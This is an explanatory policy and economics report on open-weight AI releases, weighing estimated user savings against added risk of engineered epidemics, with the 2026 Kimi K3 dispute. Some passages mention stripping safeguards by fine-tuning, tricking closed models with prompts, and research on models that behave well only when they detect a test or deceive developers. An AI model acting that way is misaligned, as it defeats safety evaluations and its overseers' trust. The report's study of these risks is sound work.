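# Weighing the benefits of open-weight AI models against the risk of mass-casualty misuse

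## What an open-weight release is and what must be compared

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Businesses, universities and public agencies use such models because they are cheap, can process private data on the user's own computers, and can be adapted to purposes the developer didn't foresee. People who intend harm can use and adapt them too. Much of that harm would be ordinary crime, but some could be far worse, such as a deliberately caused epidemic that kills thousands or millions of people. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to allow it, must therefore weigh everyday benefits against a small increase in the chance of such a catastrophe.

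### Weights and who holds them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The model's weights, or parameters, are numbers used in those operations. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

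With a closed model, the developer keeps the file. Users send inputs to a service that the developer or a licensed host runs, and get outputs back. The operator can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. People can get around these safeguards, for instance with prompts written to trick the model, but the operator can watch for such attempts and respond.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are public but whose full training code and data are not. A fully open model, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, also comes with the code and data, so outsiders can study what went into it or repeat the training. This difference matters a good deal to scientists but has very little effect on the risk of misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and alter it.

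Developers also have choices in between, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, releasing a model in stages and watching for trouble at each one, or attaching licence terms. People use the labels loosely, as with Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released in July 2026. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that its maker described it as open source. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the licence requires large businesses selling the model as a service to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, and that Moonshot's own materials consistently use the term "open weight". Such a licence can bring in money from companies that obey the law, but it does nothing to stop someone from using the model to commit a crime.

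### Why a release cannot be undone

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, that it needed a licence to make two of them available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, but it was able to comply by switching both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

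The developer of an open-weight model has no such switch. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave the reasons in a 2024 report on open models. A platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can take a file down, but people who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that has no central party able to stop distribution. The developer also cannot see what users do with a model they run on their own machines.

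Copies of an open-weight model change as they spread. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) described how companies download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. The committees put the computing cost of doing this to one recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars.

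A model's size partly limits who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who use a model that large will rent it from a commercial data centre, where NTIA noted that legal tools such as takedown requests are more effective. A government could make K3 harder to use, but it could not get the copies back. Waiting to publish therefore has some value of its own, because a developer that holds its weights can still publish them next year but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

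### The comparison in one line

The value of a release, with both terms measured against a stated counterfactual, is:

net value = marginal benefit − (added probability of catastrophe × loss)

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the release. If a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later, the release accounts for roughly three months of savings and extra danger, and for little of what people do with such models afterwards. Benefits and risks must be measured against the same counterfactual. Advocates of openness break this rule if they count the savings from all open models but only the risk that the newest one adds to the others, and critics break it if they count every danger of AI-assisted biology but only the benefits that closed models could not have supplied.

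NTIA's report was the first official US statement of this marginal approach. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly large, general-purpose models that could also be used to cause serious harm. NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it was larger for open weights than for closed ones, was larger than for other technologies such as search engines or small AI models, and came from future releases, beyond any from weights already in circulation. NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. A long run of releases, each barely more dangerous than the last, could add up to a large risk even if none of them failed the marginal test.

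The second term of the formula is an expected value, which is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300. This is the average loss over many such houses, not the amount any one owner loses, and an insurer can use it to set a premium.

Deaths and savings must be expressed in the same unit before one can be subtracted from the other. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. Imagine a town of 100,000 people, each willing to pay $100 for a measure that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that town is $10 million. US federal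 agencies use figures somewhat above this. Because the value is based on choices about small risks spread over many people, applying it to the death of a million people at once extends it well beyond those choices.

Invented figures can illustrate how to compare the benefits with the risk. Suppose a release saves its users $5 billion a year and raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills one million people by 1 in 10,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the epidemic would be a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss from the release is then $1 billion a year, which leaves a net benefit of $4 billion. If the release instead raises the chance by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, which exceeds the savings by $5 billion.

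### Why the two sides are hard to compare

The answer in that example depended on whether a probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and experience gives almost no help in telling those apart. The insurer can check its estimate because it insures 100,000 houses and sees about a hundred fires a year. There is no such record for AI-assisted epidemics. If the true added chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of ten years without the extra catastrophe is 99.9%. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, that probability is 99.0%. A decade without the extra catastrophe would therefore be nearly as likely under the estimate that favours release as under the one that weighs against it.

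Smaller harms involving open models are on record. According to public reports cited by the House committees, whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such cases are some evidence of how readily criminals take up open models, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone will use one to cause mass deaths, because causing an epidemic requires different skills, materials and, above all, motives.

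Benefits, by contrast, reach millions of people in small amounts, often unnoticed. Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Qwen, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. If that makes a booking a few cents cheaper, guests won't notice. A researcher could in principle add up such savings from company accounts, but the House committees found much of the American use of Chinese open models hard to track.

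In the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wrote that putting numbers on the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with a perfect forecast of what future models could do. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only when it is too late to withhold it.

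### The dispute of July 2026

The question became urgent in Washington when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The model came close to the best American systems at a fraction of their cost. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to keep Chinese open models out of American companies. In 2025, officials had considered several ways to do this, including a trade blacklist and an order making US hosts liable for security breaches, but colleagues who opposed regulation had blocked them all. According to The Decoder's account of New York Times reporting, the options now under debate included sanctions and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

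Industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and PPC Land put the total at 77. The signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own systems. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that openness may make AI safer, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and because many outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss. In the formula's terms, they claimed a large benefit and an added probability that might be negative.

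Anthropic, the only frontier developer that had not signed, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July, the day Moonshot put K3's weights online. Amodei opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition and do nothing about misuse, because the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. By that argument, such a ban would reduce the first term of the formula and leave the second unchanged. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker ones exempt. He added that the testing would have to be global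 and include China to work.

The main disagreement was over the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. Amodei thought it at least as likely to favour attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years even in a crash programme. The letter's evidence came from open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. That analogy is weak for biology. Scrutiny protects software users because people find flaws and write fixes, which users then install. Nobody can force a fix onto a copy of a model that a would-be attacker has already downloaded, and no vaccine for a new virus is ready within days. The analogy holds up better for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

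Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they signed. Sacks's objection to a testing regime is more substantial. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted him warning that a federal regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap American companies against Chinese ones that face no such wait. The comparison should count that delay as a loss of benefits.

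On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that they placed it well below other frontier models. A test like this can show what a model is able to do, but the added probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would try to cause one and what other tools they have.

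### US policy since the NTIA report

In a 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and gather evidence before acting. President Trump has since rescinded the executive order that commissioned the report, and the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* was more favorable to open models. It called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and directed NTIA to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

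In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The benchmarks are classified and concern cyber capabilities. On 4 August officials briefed companies on the resulting framework, which covered only closed models, according to people familiar with the meetings cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This leaves out open-weight releases, for which testing beforehand is most useful because nobody can reverse them. Officials told the same companies that they might add open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), and nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to do so.

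Since then the argument in Washington has been mostly about China. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. By mid-November the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it had not restricted the Chinese developers. On 20 November the House committees' report recommended building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a separate worry from mass-casualty misuse. An equally capable American open-weight model would reduce that dependence but would be just as useful to a would-be attacker.

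## How much money open models save and how they affect competition

Software companies usually pay for AI models by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a word. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model and sell access to it, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. A closed model has a single seller, or a few licensed hosts that charge the same price. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, some open models had as many as 19 hosts in September 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5.

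Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used OpenRouter's data to estimate the value of cheaper models to users. In the summer of 2025, a million tokens cost an average of $1.86 from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue.

### From OpenRouter to $24.8 billion

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens that summer, while Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18. Qwen scored 75% to GPT-4.1's 67% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 52% to 46% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Developers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

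Nagle and Yue looked for such pairs across the whole marketplace. For each week from June to August 2025, they searched for an open model that was both cheaper and higher-scoring than each closed model in use. If they found one, they recalculated the bill as if all of the closed model's usage had moved to it. Otherwise, they left that usage unchanged. They did this separately for four benchmarks. When several open models qualified, they tried choosing the highest-scoring model, the cheapest, and the one with the best ratio of performance to price.

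By this test, about 92% of the closed models had a cheaper and better open alternative, and those closed models accounted for 79% of closed-model tokens. Switching to the open alternatives would have cut total spending by 57.4% to 80.0%, depending on the benchmark and the rule, with a median of 70.6%. Over a full year, the savings would be between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter alone.

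OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue extrapolated to the rest by assuming that customers elsewhere choose models as OpenRouter's do. They called this a very strong assumption. They estimated total spending in 2025 at $35.1 billion, and a savings rate of 70.6% gives savings of $24.8 billion. Their estimates range from $20.1 billion, using the same market size and the lowest savings rate, to $48.3 billion, using the highest rate and a market size of $60.4 billion.

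All of these figures are latent savings, meaning money that users of closed models could have saved by switching and did not.

### What users of open models save already

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users would spend if open models did not exist. Moving each open model's users to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well would raise total spending by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market. This increase is the realised value of open models, and its upper end is about a twentieth of the latent savings.

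The saving is so small partly because open models accounted for only about 4% of spending, and partly because many of them have cheap closed substitutes, such as the smallest versions of Google's Gemini. Together, the two results imply that users of open models would have paid between a quarter and five-sixths more without them. That is a real saving, but much smaller than the eightfold difference between the average prices.

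The reverse test is also more relevant to a release decision, because it compares open models with the best closed alternative. The $24.8 billion figure comes from comparing them with whatever closed model people were using, which was often old or expensive. Part of that saving should not be credited to open weights because, as Nagle and Yue acknowledged, users could also get it by moving to a newer and cheaper closed model.

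Both figures describe open models as a group, and a single release is worth less. Nagle and Yue traced much of the advantage to six models, including two from DeepSeek and one each from the Qwen and Kimi families. If one developer had withheld its model, many users could have used the next best open one at a slightly higher price or lower quality.

However, the realised figure leaves out a good deal of use. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers pays no host, so its savings do not appear in OpenRouter's data. Nagle and Yue also excluded fine-tuned models, although Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone by August 2026 (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). The figure also omits subscription chatbots, image and video generators, and the value of what other developers learn from open models. Nagle and Yue thought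 that this learning and fine-tuning might together be worth more than everything they had measured.

### How the figure grows with the market

Of the two numbers behind the $24.8 billion, the size of the market is the shakier one. It comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and reported that spending on access to models had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. Nagle and Yue treated the first figure as the total for 2024 and the second as the total for the first half of 2025. They then fitted an exponential curve:

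f(t) = A·e^(kt)

f(t) is the yearly rate of spending, in billions of dollars, and t is the number of years since the start of 2024. Setting the area under the curve to 3.5 for 2024 and 8.4 for the first half of 2025 gives A ≈ 0.9 and k ≈ 2.3. Spending then grows tenfold a year and totals $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025, which brings the whole year to $35.1 billion. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line fitted to the same two figures gives $21.2 billion for all of 2025, and a power law gives $24.9 billion.

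The $8.4 billion may not be a six-month total. Menlo's announcement, carried in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, dated the $3.5 billion to November 2024 and the $8.4 billion to the middle of 2025, so they sound like yearly rates at those dates. In December, Menlo's Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) put full-year spending on model access at $12.5 billion in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. If companies had already spent $8.4 billion by June, they would have spent only $4.1 billion in the second half, even though the market was growing fast. The December figure excludes what cloud companies charge for running models, which could explain some of the gap. But more likely, Nagle and Yue's base is too high, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

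The table applies their median savings rate of 70.6%, and their realised rate of 1.0% to 3.5%, to several market sizes.

| Assumed yearly spending | Basis | Latent savings | Realised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | Full-year 2025 figure from Tully and colleagues | $8.8 billion | $125–440 million |
| $21.2 billion | Straight line | $15.0 billion | $210–740 million |
| $35.1 billion | Exponential curve | $24.8 billion | $350 million–$1.23 billion |
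| $60.4 billion | Scaled up from OpenAI's estimated revenue | $42.6 billion | $600 million–$2.1 billion |
| $100 billion | Illustration for a larger market in 2026 | $70.6 billion | $1.0–3.5 billion |

The last row is an illustration because estimates of the market vary too widely to give a firm figure for 2026. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* noted that four widely cited figures published in 2025 for business revenue from AI differ by a factor of 40, largely because they count different things. The yearly revenue rates that vendors disclosed add up to between $100 billion and $135 billion worldwide, but that total covers much more than paid access to models.

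The row also assumes that people still choose models as they did in the summer of 2025. Tully and colleagues report that open models' share of use in American companies fell from 19% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, and that Chinese open models made up only 1% of the total. On OpenRouter, by contrast, cheap open models processed large volumes of tokens, while Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens but roughly half of the spending, Fortune (2026) reported in August. If open models' share of use doubled and nothing else changed, their realised value would also double, to between $2 billion and $7 billion in the $100 billion market.

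### Why users pay more for closed models

A company that pays ten times as much for a lower-scoring model may be making a mistake, or it may know something the benchmark doesn't measure. The more often it is a mistake, the more of the latent saving is real.

Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores, but they do not claim to know why. They treat the forgone savings as the value that customers implicitly place on everything else, such as reliability, legal recourse against an established supplier, and not having to rebuild software. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that the $25 billion estimate leaves out switching costs, which can be large for a company that has built a system around one model. For example, a firm that saved $100,000 on tokens in the first year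 but spent $150,000 on rebuilding and testing would lose $50,000 that year.

Nagle also described misconceptions, such as the belief that using an open model makes a company's private data public, even if the company runs the model on its own servers. Companies that avoid open models because of such misconceptions miss out on real savings, which they could gain with better information.

The choice of benchmarks probably inflates the estimate. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models took in $2.7 million of the roughly $4.3 million that went to OpenRouter's ten largest developers. Their main strength was programming, where Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 42% of the market in mid-2025. But LiveCodeBench consists of short competition problems, which are a weak test of how well a model changes a large existing program. An open model that wins on those problems, or on multiple-choice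 science questions, may be a poor replacement for the work customers paid for.

Menlo's survey supports this. Only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, and buyers generally chose better performance over a lower price. Menlo judged that open models trailed closed ones by nine to twelve months, while the lag on Nagle and Yue's benchmarks was three to six months. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, and in OpenRouter, a marketplace where open models compete, so it has a financial interest in both.

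Nagle and Yue assumed that the replacement model would use as many tokens as the original, which can also be misleading. Some models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one that uses three times as many tokens costs three times as much per answer at the same token price.

What users save by switching to an open model is partly a transfer from the closed developer. Suppose the developer charges $2.00 for a million tokens that cost it $0.40 to produce, and a customer moves to an open model that costs $0.20 to run and sells for the same amount. The customer saves $1.80, but $1.60 of that was the developer's margin. Society saves only $0.20 of computing, plus whatever it gains if the lower price leads people to use AI for things they couldn't afford before. A government deciding for the whole country should count society's gain rather than the customer's, or explain why it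 values a dollar in customers' hands more than one in the developer's. The developer may also have been using its margin to fund its next model.

### Savings that would have come anyway

The price of AI has been falling quickly for everyone. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the hardest part of GPQA for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

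A 70.6% saving is the same as a 3.4-fold cut in price. At a decline of 13-fold a year, prices fall that far in just under six months. Prices fall more slowly as a level of performance gets older. Roodman and Bye found a rate of 4.7-fold a year after two years, at which the same cut takes about nine and a half months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. At 3-fold a year, the cut would take a little over a year.

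Both OpenAI models in the example are closed, so a customer who can wait and who switches to newer models as they appear would get much of the saving without using an open one. The economist Alex Tabarrok used the same figures in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) to argue that open models threaten the leading closed developers less than it seems, because those developers' own models are also rapidly getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

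Falling prices limit the value of one release more than the value of open models in general. If open and closed prices fall at the same speed, the percentage gap between them stays the same, and users of open models keep saving every year as long as they move to new ones. A model that costs an eighth as much as its closed rivals today would lose that advantage in about ten months if their prices fell 13-fold a year and its own running cost stayed the same. A developer that counts several years of savings from one release is therefore probably overestimating its value.

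Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Open models are part of that competition, so an estimate of their savings also shouldn't subtract the whole price decline as something that would have happened without them.

### Whether open models hold down closed prices

A company that uses only closed models still benefits from open ones if its supplier keeps prices low to stop it from switching. Nagle and Yue's reverse test does not measure this benefit, because it removes open models but leaves closed-model prices unchanged.

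Even a small effect of open models on closed-model prices would matter more than the direct savings, because closed models take in about 96% of spending. If closed-model prices would be 3.7% higher without open rivals, and customers kept buying the same amount, the extra cost would equal the top of Nagle and Yue's range for realised savings. A 5% price difference would be worth about $1.7 billion a year in a $35.1 billion market.

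The evidence that open models push down the prices of closed ones is indirect. Nagle and Yue thought this effect was likely but could not measure it or rule out other explanations for the prices they saw, such as closed developers selling below cost to drive out rivals. During their five months of data, prices within each closed model family hardly changed, even though open alternatives cost a fraction as much. This counts against the idea that developers quickly match open prices on existing models. They may instead respond by releasing cheaper new models, possibly including the small versions of Gemini and GPT.

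Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Open models would produce this pattern if they caught up with a closed developer and ended its temporary monopoly, but so would competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or technical progress alone.

According to Fortune, the market had split by August 2026 into a premium segment for the hardest work and a cheap one where open models did well. Closed models without a clear advantage fit neither segment well. If that is right, open models mainly put pressure on mid-range closed models and less on the best ones, where most of the money is. A direct test would compare closed models' prices before and after a similarly capable open model appears, using closed models that still have no open rival as a control group.

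### When more openness can make users worse off

Customers may not keep all the gains from lower prices and easier switching, because a developer can respond by changing what it charges. Xu and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of three companies. An incumbent developer sets a fee for its AI model and decides how open to make it. A second company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for its own product. Later an entrant offers a rival AI model, and the deployer chooses whether to switch.

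Openness has two effects on the incumbent. It makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more, but the published information also makes it easier to adapt the rival's. Meanwhile the deployer is gaining experience with the incumbent's AI model, which gives it a reason to stay. What the incumbent does depends on how strong that experience effect is:

- If it is weak, the incumbent expects to lose the customer anyway. It opens the AI model fully and charges a high fee while it can.
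- If it is stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The incumbent still charges a high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder.
- If it is very strong, the incumbent charges a low fee to encourage use, and can afford to be more open because the customer's experience will hold it in place.

If a government requires full openness, the incumbent in the third case can no longer keep the customer, so it replaces its low fee with a high one. The deployer may then do less with the AI model, even though adapting it has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss is larger than the later gain from easier switching. Otherwise, the requirement leaves welfare the same or better. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can take its experience to a new AI model.

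A small subsidy for using AI models can also backfire, in some cases leading the incumbent to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. Governments that pay companies to adopt open models could face this problem, though the analysis covers any AI model a deployer pays for.

Xu and colleagues show what can happen under stated assumptions, but they do not estimate how often it does. They hold the quality of the incumbent's basic AI model fixed, so they do not examine whether tougher competition leaves developers with less money for training, and they leave out misuse. The lesson for the real market is that openness helps customers most when their skills and software work with many different models. The evidence on that point is mixed. Menlo Ventures found that changing suppliers was relatively easy but that few companies did it.

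### What other estimates measure

Advocates of openness sometimes cite much larger numbers than Nagle and Yue's realised value. Most of them answer a different question.

Several estimates of these savings come from open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou distinguished its replacement value, the cost of rewriting the code once, from its usage value, the cost if every company using the code had to replace it separately. Usage value is far larger because thousands of companies may rely on the same code. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) reports that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. In their reverse test, Nagle and Yue apply similar reasoning to AI models and find an increase of only 1.0% to 3.5%. The difference is not surprising, since open-source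 code is built into a large share of the world's software and often has no cheap substitute, while users of open AI models can switch to inexpensive closed ones.

Economists have also used statistical comparisons to estimate how much open-source software adds to GDP. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 study that estimated a long-run contribution of about 2.2% of GDP, and a 2021 European Commission study that estimated gains of €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the EU from earlier forms of openness. This approach can capture indirect benefits, such as new companies, that a comparison of prices misses. But it is hard to separate cause from effect this way, because countries with many skilled programmers tend both to write more open-source code and to grow for other reasons. *Beyond the Binary* notes that studies of open-weight models themselves are limited,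 and it offers the older figures only as a sign of what these models might contribute.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used surveys to estimate that AI chatbots provide $97 billion of consumer surplus, according to Nagle and Yue. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who values a chatbot at $50 a month and pays $20 has a surplus of $30. The estimate covers closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most of that surplus would remain if open models disappeared, so it would be a mistake to count the $97 billion as a benefit of open weights.

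Business surveys also show high adoption. A 2025 report by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, found that 89% of organisations using AI had open-source AI somewhere in their systems and that two-thirds of organisations thought it cheaper to deploy. Meta, which was then releasing the open Llama models, commissioned the report, and Nagle is the foundation's advising chief economist. The 89% is consistent with the 11% share of use that Tully and colleagues found, because a company that runs one small open model and uses closed models for everything else counts fully towards the 89% but adds very little to the 11%.

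### Whether developers will keep releasing open models

Future savings depend on companies continuing to give away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to work out why companies do this. They used data from Hugging Face and developers' documentation to build a statistical model in which each developer chooses how open to be, and other companies then choose which AI model to build on. They estimated the payoffs that would make the observed choices sensible.

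Jamison and Yu's preliminary estimates are that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore expect a later reward. In their account, the reward comes when a developer learns from other companies' adaptations of its open model and builds a better successor, which attracts more users. The Public Utility Research Center at the University of Florida funded the study. It estimates the developers' own payoffs in units that do not translate into dollars, so its results cannot be added to the users' savings.

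The supply of open models may be less secure than current prices make it look. A developer that opens its models to win a future market may stop once it has won or given up on that market. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025, but Xu and colleagues note that it released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction, releasing the open gpt-oss models in August 2025 but keeping its best models closed.

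## Benefits without a price: research, scrutiny, privacy and spread of power

Users of open models save an estimated $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, but that figure leaves out much of what advocates of openness value most. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists research, outside evaluation, adaptation to minority languages, access for poor regions and private use among the other benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds defence against cyberattacks and a wider spread of power. This framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, which releases open models itself.

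Neither document puts a dollar value on any of these benefits. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement but leave out the condition about capability, even though their framework covers the most capable open models, which are the least likely to meet it.

### Research on how models work

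Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and change them to see how the answer changes. Mechanistic interpretability is based on this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, examined how models distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a safety evaluation and then cause harm. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They extracted a pattern in the model's activations that tracked the difference, then added it back at various strengths to push the model towards or away from treating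 a conversation as a test. Both steps require access to the activations, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared more than 250 publications whose methods needed model weights with more than 130 that used closed models. CSET found seven kinds of use in the open-model work, whereas researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompting (sending inputs and studying the outputs). Because CSET selected the first group for needing weights, it shows how varied such work is but not how common.

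*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common safety research that needs public weights is. Of 2,182 AI safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, 37.6%, or about 820, analysed model internals. Not all of these needed public weights, since a company's staff can examine its own closed models, but some of the papers on attacks and alignment training probably did.

A closed developer could offer structured access, which lets vetted researchers run such experiments on its servers without getting a copy of the model. If many researchers had this access, open weights would add much less. But *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) states that only large corporations have access to unfiltered models so far.

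It is also unclear how much this research improves safety. Barez and colleagues doubt whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have made little use of interpretability in the systems they sell. A count of papers therefore measures how much research open weights make possible, but is little guide to how much that research reduces risk.

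### Replication and outside scrutiny

A scientist who used a closed model last year may be unable to repeat the experiment, because companies update and retire their models. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers on language processing published between 2018 and June 2026 and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About 34% of these used at least one model that its developer had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, or about 7%, all the closed models used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so it is often unclear which version the researchers ran, even when the model is still available.

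An archived copy of an open model avoids these problems. Closed models allow partial remedies. Dong and colleagues suggest that scientists publish the raw outputs or also report results from a named open model as a substitute. Developers could also keep retired models running for researchers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that the access a study needs depends on its question, and that many valid inferences require information available only for open-weight models. For most replication, though, the model has to be stable and available but doesn't have to be the most capable one.

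Repeating a model's training also requires its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which analyzed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, found that developers had become less open about their training data.

Scientists use open models heavily, but not always for replication. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 that used language models in their research. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the open-weight share reached 44% in the first half of 2026. Qwen models made up half of that share, while the shares of the Western families Llama and Mistral had fallen since 2025. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model. Dunivin concluded that markets, platforms and geography explain the growth in open-weight use better than a general turn towards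 open science. Many of these researchers could probably have done the same work by prompting a closed model, so the 44% overstates what open weights add.

Outside scrutiny works in a similar way. Anyone can test an open model for bias, security flaws and false claims by its developer, using the same tools as an attacker. Bengio and colleagues think this makes finding flaws more likely, but not guaranteed. Published audits are rare, making up only 0.4% of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, or about nine.

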